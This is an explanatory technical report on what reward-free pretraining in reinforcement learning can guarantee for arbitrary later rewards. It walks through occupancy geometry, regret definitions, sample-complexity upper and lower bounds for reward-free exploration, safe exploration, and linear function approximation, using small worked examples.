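# What reward-free pretraining guarantees for arbitrary downstream rewards

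## The problem: preparing an agent before its reward is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to each situation. Usually the designer chooses the reward before training, so a new reward means training again. In reward-free pretraining, the agent first interacts with an environment without any reward, or learns from recordings of what happened there, and only afterwards receives a reward function it has to do well on.

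*I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) pretrained a single controller for a humanoid robot, then gave it rewards for carrying, pushing and kicking a box, without further training. The controller succeeded in 94.3% of ordinary carrying trials and in 89.3% of carrying trials in which the robot had fallen, compared with 1.3% of the latter for a competing planning-based method. These results are good evidence that the controller can handle box tasks, but much weaker evidence about rewards in general, because the pretraining data already contained carrying, pushing and kicking, and the team added auxiliary rewards for smooth control and wrote a separate reward for each phase of a task. We can't tell from these results how the controller would perform on a reward the team did not have in mind. For that we need a guarantee, which we can state only after defining some terms.

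### Basic terms

A controlled Markov process consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution $\mu$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. For example, suppose a robot moves around a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom. The states are the rooms, and the actions are to stay put or to head for a neighbouring room. Heading for the kitchen always works, but the bedroom door sticks, so heading for the bedroom works four times in five. The process doesn't include a goal. A reward function $r(s,a)$ adds one, for instance by giving 1 for every step in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

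A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one action per state, as in "go to the kitchen and stay there", or random, as in "toss a coin in the hall". Since the process may run forever, a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. Some of the theory instead uses a horizon, a fixed number of steps $H$ after which the episode ends.

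The return of a policy is its expected discounted total of reward,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and the value of a state is the same total counted from that state. Suppose the robot starts in the hall with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the kitchen reward. Going to the kitchen and staying earns $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, and the value of the kitchen itself under this policy is 10. A restless policy that shuttles between hall and kitchen collects only on every second step and earns about 4.74. Regret is the return of the best policy for a reward minus the return of the policy actually used. No policy earns more than 9 from the hall, so shuttling has a regret of about 4.26.

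### Occupancy and the two facts about corners

There is another way to get these returns, which is to work out where a policy spends its time and bring in the reward afterwards. The occupancy of a policy is its share of discounted time in each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Summing the shares over actions gives 0.1 for the hall and 0.9 for the kitchen under the policy that stays in the kitchen, and about 0.53 and 0.47 under the shuttling policy.

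Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out the step from occupancy to return. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $\Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a)$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add over $t$, and swap the two sums, which is legitimate because a bounded reward and a discount below 1 make the series converge. Everything that multiplies $r(s,a)$ is then the occupancy of that pair, up to the constant:

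$$(1-\gamma)\, J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = d_\pi \cdot r.$$

For the robot in the kitchen, both sides of the identity equal 0.9. It separates the environment and the policy, which enter only through $d_\pi$, from the reward, which enters only through $r$. An agent can study $d_\pi$ before any reward exists.

Which occupancies can the agent achieve? The time spent in a state has to match the time that flows into it, from the starting distribution and from other states:

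$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a'), \qquad d \ge 0.$$

With finitely many states and actions, these are linear conditions on a bounded set, so the achievable occupancies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The convexity also follows from tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose which of two policies to follow to the end, since the resulting occupancy lies on the line between theirs. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give an ordinary policy that has the same occupancy without the coin toss. In each state, it mixes the two policies' actions in proportion to the time each policy spends there. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, add that every achievable occupancy is a weighted average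 of the occupancies of deterministic policies, and that finding an optimal policy is therefore a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function over a polytope.

Two facts follow, and most later results lean on them.

For every reward, some corner of the polytope is optimal. Any achievable occupancy is a weighted average of corners, so its return is the same weighted average of the corners' returns and cannot exceed the largest of them.

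Conversely, every corner is optimal for some reward. A corner is not a mixture of other points of the polytope, so some plane touches the polytope only at that corner. If we use the coordinates of a vector perpendicular to that plane, pointing away from the polytope, as the reward, the corner scores strictly higher than every other achievable occupancy. If ties counted, the claim would be trivial, because every policy is optimal under a reward of zero. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so we can also fit it into the range from 0 to 1.

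If the reward may depend on actions, the corners are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the counterpart for undiscounted long-run averages. If the reward depends only on states, only the time spent in each state matters, and some deterministic policies are no longer corners. Shuttling is one of these policies, because the robot's point (0.53, 0.47) lies between (1, 0), for staying in the hall, and (0.1, 0.9). No reward on rooms therefore makes shuttling the only best policy, so an agent preparing only for such rewards can leave it out.

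### A choice among four lotteries

The rest of this report uses a smaller example, in which the agent chooses once among four actions. Each action leads to one of three permanent outcomes, x, y or z, with its own probabilities. Ignoring the start state, an action's occupancy is its list of outcome probabilities. The last column gives the return for the reward "avoid z", which is 1 in x or y and 0 in z.

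| Action | x | y | z | Return for "avoid z" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

All four are corners, because each is strictly best for some reward. A is best if only x is rewarded, B if only y is, and C if only z is. D is best if the reward is for avoiding z, because it ends in z 2% of the time, compared with 5% for A or B. No mixture of A, B and C ends in z less than 5% of the time, so D is not a mixture of them, even though it looks like a compromise between A and B.

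D is also easy to miss. If x is worth 1 and z is worth 0, D beats A only when y is worth more than about 0.93. If we draw each outcome's value independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, D is the best action in roughly 2.3% of draws.

### Four questions that fix a guarantee

"The agent is ready for any reward" is not yet a claim that anyone could prove or refute. It becomes one after four choices.

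Guarantees differ in which rewards they cover. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) allows any reward between 0 and 1 for each state, action and time step. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) allows only weighted sums of known features of the environment, with a weight vector of length at most 1. Both limit the scale of the reward, and worst-case regret requires some such limit. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the regret by ten without changing the best policy, so without a limit the worst case is either zero or infinite.

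Then there is the matter of whether the promise holds for the worst reward or on average. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of rewards covered and $\pi_r$ for the policy that the agent returns when it receives $r$. The worst-case regret is

$$\sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big[\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_r)\Big],$$

and the average regret under a reward prior $\beta$, a probability distribution over the rewards the agent may receive, is

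$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta} \Big[\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_r)\Big].$$

Worst-case and average regret can differ greatly. Suppose an agent has stored actions A, B and C but not D, and picks the best of the three for each reward. Over all rewards between 0 and 1, its worst-case regret is 0.03, which occurs on "avoid z". Its average regret under the even prior just described is about 0.00017, because D is rarely the best action and, when it is, beats the others by little. A designer who tests on random rewards would consider this agent finished, even though it runs two and a half times the necessary risk when the task is to avoid z.

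Jin and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee that holds, with high probability, for any number of rewards at once, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing how the agent did on the last. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, instead maximises expected return over a prior on rewards. This is equivalent to minimising expected regret, because the best attainable return does not depend on what the agent has learned. That best return, averaged over a prior and normalised, is also what Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The weakness of averaging is that the designer seldom knows the true distribution of later tasks, and an average over the wrong distribution gives little guarantee.

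The worst-case reward can depend on whether we measure return or regret. Zahavy and colleagues maximise the lowest return. For the agent that holds A, B and C, return is lowest under a reward that penalises x, y and z equally. Every action then scores the same, so the regret is zero and no preparation would have helped. Regret distinguishes poor preparation from a reward under which no agent could do well, which seems the better reason to prefer it here.

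The amount of work allowed after the reward arrives also varies widely. Jin and colleagues forbid new data but let the agent plan without limit using the data it has collected. Zero-shot reinforcement learning also forbids planning and further training. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier permit only elementary computations at that point in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), and Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues try to define "elementary" more precisely in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their strictest standard, instant extraction, requires that the computation needed to produce a policy not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. An agent that compares A, B and C one by one fails this standard, even though searching three items takes little computation, and Di Ventura and colleagues treat such searches as a grey area.

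Finally, a score needs a baseline. Regret compares the agent with the best policy in the real environment. That is the right comparison for a theorem, but in an experiment the best policy's score is usually unknown. Touati and colleagues compare the agent with an ordinary learner trained on the same data, labelled with the reward. Their best method reached 85% of that learner's score when the data were good. This comparison measures how much the agent lost by not knowing the reward in advance, but it misses any loss that both learners suffer because of the data. If the data never show the bedroom, both may do badly on a bedroom reward, and the ratio of their scores can still be high.

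### Why not store every optimal policy?

Touati and colleagues describe a simple solution that would work with unlimited memory and computing time. It lists all rewards up to some precision, computes the best policy for each in advance, and looks up the nearest listed reward when the actual one arrives. If every reward value lies between 0 and 1 and the list rounds each to the nearest tenth, no value is off by more than 0.05. By the inner-product formula, rounding then changes the normalised return $d_\pi \cdot r$ of any policy by at most 0.05, so the looked-up policy's return is at most 0.1 below the best.

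The list of possible rewards is too long. Di Ventura and colleagues test their bounds in a toy maze of four rooms with 104 cells and four actions, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. With eleven reward levels per cell, even this maze has $11^{104}$ possible rewards, about $10^{108}$. Listing policies instead shortens the list, but there are still $4^{104}$ deterministic ones, about $4 \times 10^{62}$. Eysenbach and colleagues show that there can be as many corners as deterministic policies. The skill-learning methods they analyse find, under a mild condition, at most one skill per state. In a continuous environment, such as a walking robot's, even a single reward function has infinitely many entries.

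Yet a planner that knows the maze's layout can easily solve it for any one reward by linear programming. The list is hopeless because it handles every reward separately, although the solutions overlap heavily. Touati and colleagues point out that learning to get from a to c is not independent of learning to get from a to b and from b to c. A practical method has to exploit that overlap. Ollivier notes that if the method compresses all rewards into a fixed-size description, it has to treat some different rewards as the same. The list also assumes that the agent already knows the transition probabilities. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to learn them by acting, without a reward to indicate which parts are worth visiting.

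## Exploring without a reward: how many episodes suffice

Jin and colleagues divide preparing for any reward into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes of $H$ steps each and records the states, actions and transitions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and computes a policy from its records alone. The policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$. They ask how many episodes of exploration the agent needs to reliably compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for every reward.

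From here on, $S$ and $A$ also stand for the numbers of states and actions. Returns are undiscounted sums over the $H$ steps, so they lie between 0 and $H$. The transition probabilities $P_h$ may change with the step $h$, so occupancy also needs a step index. The occupancy $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$ under policy $\pi$. These probabilities add up to 1 at each step and to $H$ over the episode.

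An agent that acts at random can take exponentially long to reach distant states. It does better if it is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states until it has visited them often enough. Jin and colleagues analysed a version of RMAX, a classic exploration algorithm that works this way, and showed that about $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes are enough. That number also grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the permitted probability of failure. Jin and colleagues' own algorithm needs far fewer episodes than this version of RMAX.

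### Visiting every state that can matter

If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes, the agent has little chance of learning what happens there, but a reward there can hardly change any policy's expected return. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. Their algorithm is designed to cover the significant states and ignore the rest.

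1. For each state $s$ and step $h$, the agent gives itself a temporary reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$, and 0 otherwise. The return under this reward is simply the probability of getting there. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm called EULER practises on it for $N_0$ episodes, and the agent keeps every policy that EULER tried.
2. The agent edits these policies so that they choose uniformly among all actions once they arrive in $s$ at step $h$.
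3. It pools the policies for all $SH$ targets and collects $N$ new episodes, drawing a policy at random from the pool each time.
4. It estimates $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ by the fraction of its visits to $(s,a)$ at step $h$ that led to $s'$.
5. When a reward arrives, it runs any standard planner on the estimated model.

Write $\mu_h(s,a)$ for the occupancy of the pool. For every significant state and step, every action and every policy $\pi$, Jin and colleagues prove that

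$$\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH.$$

The factor of 2 arises because EULER's policies reach their target, on average, at least half as often as the best policy could. The $A$ comes from choosing an action at random on arrival, and the $SH$ comes from sharing the pool among $SH$ targets. EULER suits this task because its shortfall shrinks when the best attainable return is small, as it is for a state that is hard to reach. The number of practice episodes needed per target therefore grows like $1/\delta$, rather than the $1/\delta^2$ that a cruder guarantee would give.

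Ignoring the other states adds a bounded error, even if the model is completely wrong about them. A mistake at any one step changes the predicted return by at most $H$. There are at most $S$ such states per step, and each occurs with probability below $\delta$, so the total error over $H$ steps is at most $H^2S\delta$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which caps the error at $\varepsilon/2$.

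With enough data on the significant states, the model predicts the return of every policy under every reward to within $\varepsilon$. The regret of the planner's policy then has three parts: the error in predicting the best policy's return, the planner's own shortfall on the model, and the error in predicting the return of the policy it chose. If the planner is also accurate to $\varepsilon$, the total is at most $3\varepsilon$, and starting from $\varepsilon/3$ removes the 3. The full guarantee holds with probability at least $1-p$ after

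$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A\,\iota^3}{\varepsilon}\right], \qquad \iota = \log\frac{SAH}{p\,\varepsilon},$$

episodes, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ term pays for the data in step 3 and the $1/\varepsilon$ term for the practice in step 1.

This also explains why the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each reward after seeing the data and the agent's earlier answers. Only the data collection can fail by chance. Once the model is accurate for all policies and rewards at once, no later choice of reward can make it inaccurate, so the total risk of failure stays $p$ however many rewards follow.

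### How the bound came down

Later work kept the factor $S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ and removed powers of $H$. According to Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Kaufmann and colleagues reached $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ in 2021 and Ménard and colleagues reached $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ the same year, both up to logarithms. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, matched Ménard's bound with a different algorithm and conjectured that it was optimal. Ridel and Cohen proved the conjecture by showing that, in the worst environment, any algorithm needs on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The best previous lower bound was Jin and colleagues' $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, which holds even if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. Ridel and Cohen credit Zhang,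 Du and Ji (2021) with an algorithm that matches the order of this bound when the transition probabilities don't change between steps, so the leading term is now settled in that easier case too.

Li and colleagues also studied a weaker guarantee, called reward-agnostic exploration. The agent still explores without a reward, but the later rewards come from a class chosen independently of the data, with size at most polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes then suffice, a factor of $S$ fewer. An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs the same number in the worst case, so at this level of precision, hiding a single reward during exploration doesn't increase the number of episodes needed. Jin and colleagues had left open whether so few episodes could suffice for a reward that is fixed but hidden.

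### One policy that covers everything

The $H^3$ bounds rest on better coverage than Jin's pool provides. Ridel and Cohen explain the idea with a single exploring policy. Suppose for the moment that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can reach every state at every step. Among all achievable occupancies, it picks the one, $d^\star$, that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a,h} \log d_h(s,a).$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as any occupancy approaches zero, so the maximiser gives every combination of state, action and step positive occupancy. Such a function is called a log barrier.

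Now take any other policy $\pi$. The achievable occupancies form a convex set, so the agent can move a little way from $d^\star$ towards $d^\pi$ and still have an achievable occupancy. Since $d^\star$ is the maximum, this move can't increase the sum, and its derivative in that direction is at most zero:

$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a) - d_h^\star(s,a)}{d_h^\star(s,a)} \le 0.$$

Each of the $SAH$ terms contains a $-1$. Moving these to the other side gives

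$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\star(s,a)} \le SAH \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Jin's inequality bounds each ratio by $2SAH$. Here the sum of the ratios is at most $SAH$, so their average is at most 1.

In the example of the four lotteries, only the single choice among A, B, C and D matters, and the log barrier is highest when the agent tries each of them a quarter of the time. The four ratios then add up to 4 for every policy. Visiting the states evenly is not enough, because an agent that mixes A, B and C equally ends in x, y and z a third of the time each but never tries D, so it never learns that D is the best way to avoid z. The agent also has to try each action often enough. After about 300 tries of each, the gap between D's 2% risk of z and A's 5% is about two standard errors. A gap half as wide would take roughly four times as many tries, which is why all these bounds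 contain $1/\varepsilon^2$.

To turn coverage into a number of episodes, suppose the agent runs $N$ episodes with the exploring policy. It then visits each combination about $N d_h^\star(s,a)$ times, and its error there is roughly one over the square root of that number. An error affects the predicted return of $\pi$ in proportion to how often $\pi$ goes there. Write $\hat J_r(\pi)$ for the return that the estimated model predicts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

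$$|\hat J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi)| \lesssim \sum_{s,a,h} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\sqrt{N d_h^\star(s,a)}} \le \sqrt{\sum_{s,a,h} d_h^\pi(s,a)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\star(s,a)}} \le \sqrt{H}\,\sqrt{\frac{SAH}{N}}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N = H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$. This is below the true requirement, because the sketch leaves out two things.

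It treats the quantity that the agent estimates at each step as having size 1, but that quantity is the expected return from the next state onwards, which can be as large as $H$. Using $H$ in every term would multiply $N$ by $H^2$, which is too pessimistic because the return can't deviate from its expected value by $H$ at every step of an episode. The variance of the next state's value, summed over all the steps of an episode, equals the variance of the total return, which is at most $H^2$. The first square root above therefore becomes $\sqrt{H^2}$ instead of $\sqrt{H}$, and $N$ grows by a single factor of $H$, to $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$.

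The sketch also assumes that the reward does not depend on the data. A planner works backwards from the last step, so for a fixed reward the values it uses at step $h$ depend only on data about later steps. Once the agent has subsampled its data to remove the dependence between steps of one episode, these values are independent of the errors in the estimate of $P_h$, and the errors mostly average out. Someone who chooses the reward after seeing the data can prevent this by giving high values to the next states that happen to be overrepresented in the data and low values to the others. To guard against such rewards, the agent needs estimates that hold for all assignments of values to the $S$ states at once. The number of assignments that differ noticeably is exponential in $S$, and the required number of episodes grows with its logarithm, hence by a factor of about $S$. For a class of $m$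 rewards chosen independently of the data, the same reasoning gives a factor of only $\log m$. A class of polynomial size therefore requires few extra episodes, while a class of $2^S$ rewards would bring back the factor of $S$.

The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't compute $d^\star$ directly. Li and colleagues learn the occupancies one step at a time, with a fresh batch of episodes for each step, and then gradually improve a mixture of policies until it nearly maximises the log barrier. They add a small constant inside the logarithm to keep it finite at states the agent can't reach. Ridel and Cohen instead use one continuous run. After each episode, the agent resets its temporary reward for every combination to $1/(c+n)$, where $n$ is the number of visits so far and $c$ is a constant, and adjusts its policy towards the new reward. The slope of the log barrier at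 a combination is $1/d_h(s,a)$, so a reward that falls with the number of visits moves the policy in roughly the direction that increases the log barrier. The average of all the policies used in the run covers nearly as well as $d^\star$, except at combinations that every policy rarely visits. The run takes about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ episodes, compared with $H^6S^4A^4/\varepsilon$ for the preparatory stage of Li and colleagues.

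Both algorithms then plan pessimistically. They subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger where there is less data. This keeps the planner from choosing a route merely because a few lucky transitions made it look good.

In 2018, Hazan and colleagues had already proposed evening out the visits by searching for the policy whose occupancy has maximum entropy. Jin and colleagues calculated that this search would have to be accurate to about $1/S$ to give useful coverage, and that the number of samples then scales with $S^5$. Ridel and Cohen cite this scaling as a requirement of the method, but Jin and colleagues showed only that it is sufficient and said that a sharper analysis might give a better bound.

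### Why no algorithm can do better

To prove a lower bound, Jin and colleagues construct an environment that is hard for every algorithm. They start with one state from which every action leads to one of $2n$ end states, where the agent then stays. All the end states are almost equally likely, but each action has a hidden pattern that makes half of them slightly more likely than average, by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, and the other half slightly less likely.

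Suppose an agent does well on every reward over the end states. An observer could then work out each action's pattern by giving the agent rewards that match different patterns and noting which action it chooses, so the agent's data must contain enough information to identify the patterns. There are exponentially many clearly different patterns, so identifying one takes on the order of $n$ bits. Because the probabilities are nearly equal, each try of an action yields only about $\varepsilon^2$ bits. The agent therefore needs about $n/\varepsilon^2$ tries per action, or $nA/\varepsilon^2$ in total. With one fixed reward, it would need to know only each action's average reward, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries per action, so having to handle any reward increases the number of tries by a factor of about $n$.

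The full construction puts $n$ of these states at the bottom of a branching tree that the agent already knows how to navigate. With a reward of 1 for passing through one chosen state, the agent has to visit that state to do well, and since any of the $n$ may be chosen, it has to learn about all of them. Each episode passes through only one, so the number of episodes needed rises to $n^2A/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is proportional to $S$. The agent also collects its end state's reward at every remaining step, which multiplies the effect of a small error by about $H$. It therefore has to learn the patterns to an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H$, which multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2$.

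Ridel and Cohen add the last factor of $H$ with two changes. They let the agent wait at the top of the tree, and they make the hidden patterns differ at every step. The agent is rewarded for waiting until a particular one of $H/4$ possible moments and then heading for a particular state. Each episode reveals one state's pattern at one moment, which doesn't help at other moments, so the agent faces about $H/4$ copies of the earlier problem.

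The theorem applies when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/5$ and at most $H/48$, and it covers even algorithms that succeed only half the time. Its bound is for a worst-case environment, built so that almost every detail of the transitions is hard to detect and matters for some reward. An agent can learn what it needs much sooner in a flat where each door either always opens or never does. No algorithm can guarantee a better bound for all environments, but some may still finish early in easy ones.

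### Exploring under a safety limit

So far the agent has been free to try anything, which would be dangerous in a car. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) give the agent a cost function from the start, but no reward, and require the expected cost of its policy to stay below a limit $\tau$ in every episode. The agent can't guarantee this without prior knowledge, so they also assume a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below $\tau$ by some margin, which in practice could be a rule-based driving system.

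At first the agent runs only the baseline. As its model improves, it estimates each policy's cost and adds an upper bound on the model's error. It may run a policy only if this sum stays within the limit, and it picks the permitted policy whose outcome is most uncertain. It stops once all permitted policies have small error bounds.

The agent can learn about a policy that it may not run on its own by mixing it with a safer one. In the example of the four lotteries, suppose that ending in z has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.10 and the baseline is D. Action C ends in z 90% of the time, which is far over the limit. But a policy that plays C in one episode out of eleven and D in the others has an expected cost of exactly 0.10, so the agent may run it and learn about C. Huang and colleagues design their error bound to be concave, so the bound for a mixture is at least the weighted average of the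 bounds for its parts. The bound for C alone is therefore at most eleven times the bound for this mixture.

Once exploration is over, the agent can plan for any reward, and also for a new cost function and limit. The number of episodes is about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

if only exploration has to be safe. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and $\kappa$ is the room that the baseline leaves. Huang and colleagues scale returns to at most 1, so their $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is the same as $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ on the scale used above. If the planned policy must respect a new limit as well, the main term grows by a further factor of one over the square of the smallest such gap.

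The phrase "nearly no additional" in the paper's title is true only if we treat $\Delta$ as a constant. In the lottery example $\Delta$ is 0.08, so $1/\Delta^2$ is about 156. That figure is probably pessimistic, since the agent can try C in one episode in eleven, compared with one in four when it explores freely. The more serious limitation is that "safe" refers only to the expected cost, so an agent that uses its full allowance for a million episodes ends in z about 100,000 times. That may be acceptable if z is a dropped phone call, but if z is a crash, the agent needs a limit so low that $1/\Delta^2$ becomes very large.

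### What the bounds come to in practice

In a small environment with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 5% of the largest possible return. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ is then 6.4 million episodes for arbitrary rewards, and $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ is 320,000 for a small class of rewards. The larger number is an average of 80,000 transitions for each of the 800 combinations of state, action and step.

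These are only the leading terms. Each bound also has a term in $1/\varepsilon$, which theorists call lower-order because it becomes negligible as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is anything but negligible:

| Bound | Rewards | Leading term | Lower-order term | Leading term is larger when $\varepsilon$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | 640 million | 12.8 trillion | 0.000025 |
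| Li and colleagues | small class | 320,000 | 82 trillion | 0.000000002 |
| Ridel and Cohen | any | 6.4 million | 32 million | 0.1 |
| Ridel and Cohen | small class | 320,000 | 32 million | 0.005 |

Ridel and Cohen's improvement is therefore much larger than a comparison of leading terms suggests. The saving from a small class nearly vanishes at this accuracy, with about 32 million episodes in total against 38 million for arbitrary rewards. It is not known whether a better algorithm could recover the saving, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap to the best lower bound when $\varepsilon$ is large. Their own lower bound does not prove that 6.4 million episodes are necessary here, because with $H = 10$ it applies only up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

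These figures are not forecasts, because a working system might need far fewer episodes than the theorem provides for. Proofs of this kind are designed to get the powers of $S$, $A$, $H$ and $\varepsilon$ right, and their other factors are loose. For a small class of rewards, the constant in Ridel and Cohen's proof is nearly 300 million, before logarithms. They leave experiments to future work. Computing time is also an obstacle. With a generic solver, each update of their exploring policy takes on the order of $S^6A^3H^3$ operations, about four trillion in this example, although a reformulated version of the problem takes fewer.

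An accuracy of 0.5 can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the reward is 1 for being in a particular state at the last step and 0 otherwise, so the maximum return is 1. If the best policy succeeds 45% of the time, a policy that never succeeds has a regret of 0.45 and counts as $\varepsilon$-optimal. The designer needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$ for rewards given only once per episode, and at 0.05 the leading term for arbitrary rewards is 640 million episodes.

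Rare states raise a similar problem. With these numbers, Jin and colleagues' algorithm may ignore any state that even the best policy reaches less than once in 8,000 episodes. This is harmless only because no reward exceeds 1. If a designer considers a rare accident a thousand times worse than an ordinary loss, they have to divide all the rewards by a thousand to fit the range. To measure ordinary losses as precisely as before, they also have to divide $\varepsilon$ by a thousand, which makes the leading term a million times larger.

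All these bounds grow with the square of the number of states $S$. If a robot has ten joints and we record each angle at only ten levels, it has $10^{10}$ states, and $S^2$ alone is $10^{20}$.

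## Exploring when there are too many states to count

A camera produces far more possible states than ten joints do. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ possible versions, so an agent that treats each image as a state hardly ever sees the same state twice. If it estimates transition probabilities by counting, it usually has no data about the current image. A better algorithm can't solve this when the transitions may be arbitrary, because Ridel and Cohen's lower bound then applies to every algorithm. The agent can do better only if what it learns in one state carries over to others, and any guarantee then depends on an assumption about how it carries over.

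### Linear transitions

Theorists have mostly studied the linear Markov decision process. The designer supplies a feature map $\phi$, which describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, and assumes that for some unknown $\nu_h$ and $\theta_h$

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot \nu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h.$$

This is easiest to picture when the $d$ numbers are never negative and add up to 1. Then there are $d$ fixed probability distributions over next states, and the current state and action determine only the probability of drawing the next state from each one. The agent has only $d$ distributions to learn about, even if the environment has infinitely many states.

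To plan, the agent needs the expected value of the next state. If $V$ gives the value of each state, this is

$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)\cdot w, \qquad w = \sum_{s'} \nu_h(s')\,V(s').$$

So the agent has to estimate only the $d$ entries of $w$ at each step, which it does by linear regression on all the transitions it has recorded at that step.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, turned this into an exploration algorithm. For each step the agent keeps the matrix $\Lambda_h = I + \sum \phi\phi^\top$, summed over the pairs it has tried at that step, and measures its uncertainty about a pair by

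$$u_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\beta$ is about $dH$. If every pair has a feature of its own, the expression under the root is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of visits. In general it is small if the agent has tried pairs with similar features, even in other states. The agent rewards itself with $u_h/H$ and goes where it expects to collect the most.

More data can only lower $u_h$, so it is no greater after the last episode than in any earlier one. Wang and colleagues prove that after $K$ episodes, no policy can collect more than about $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$ in temporary reward. For a linear reward given later, the planned policy's regret is at most $H$ times this amount. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $K = d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states.

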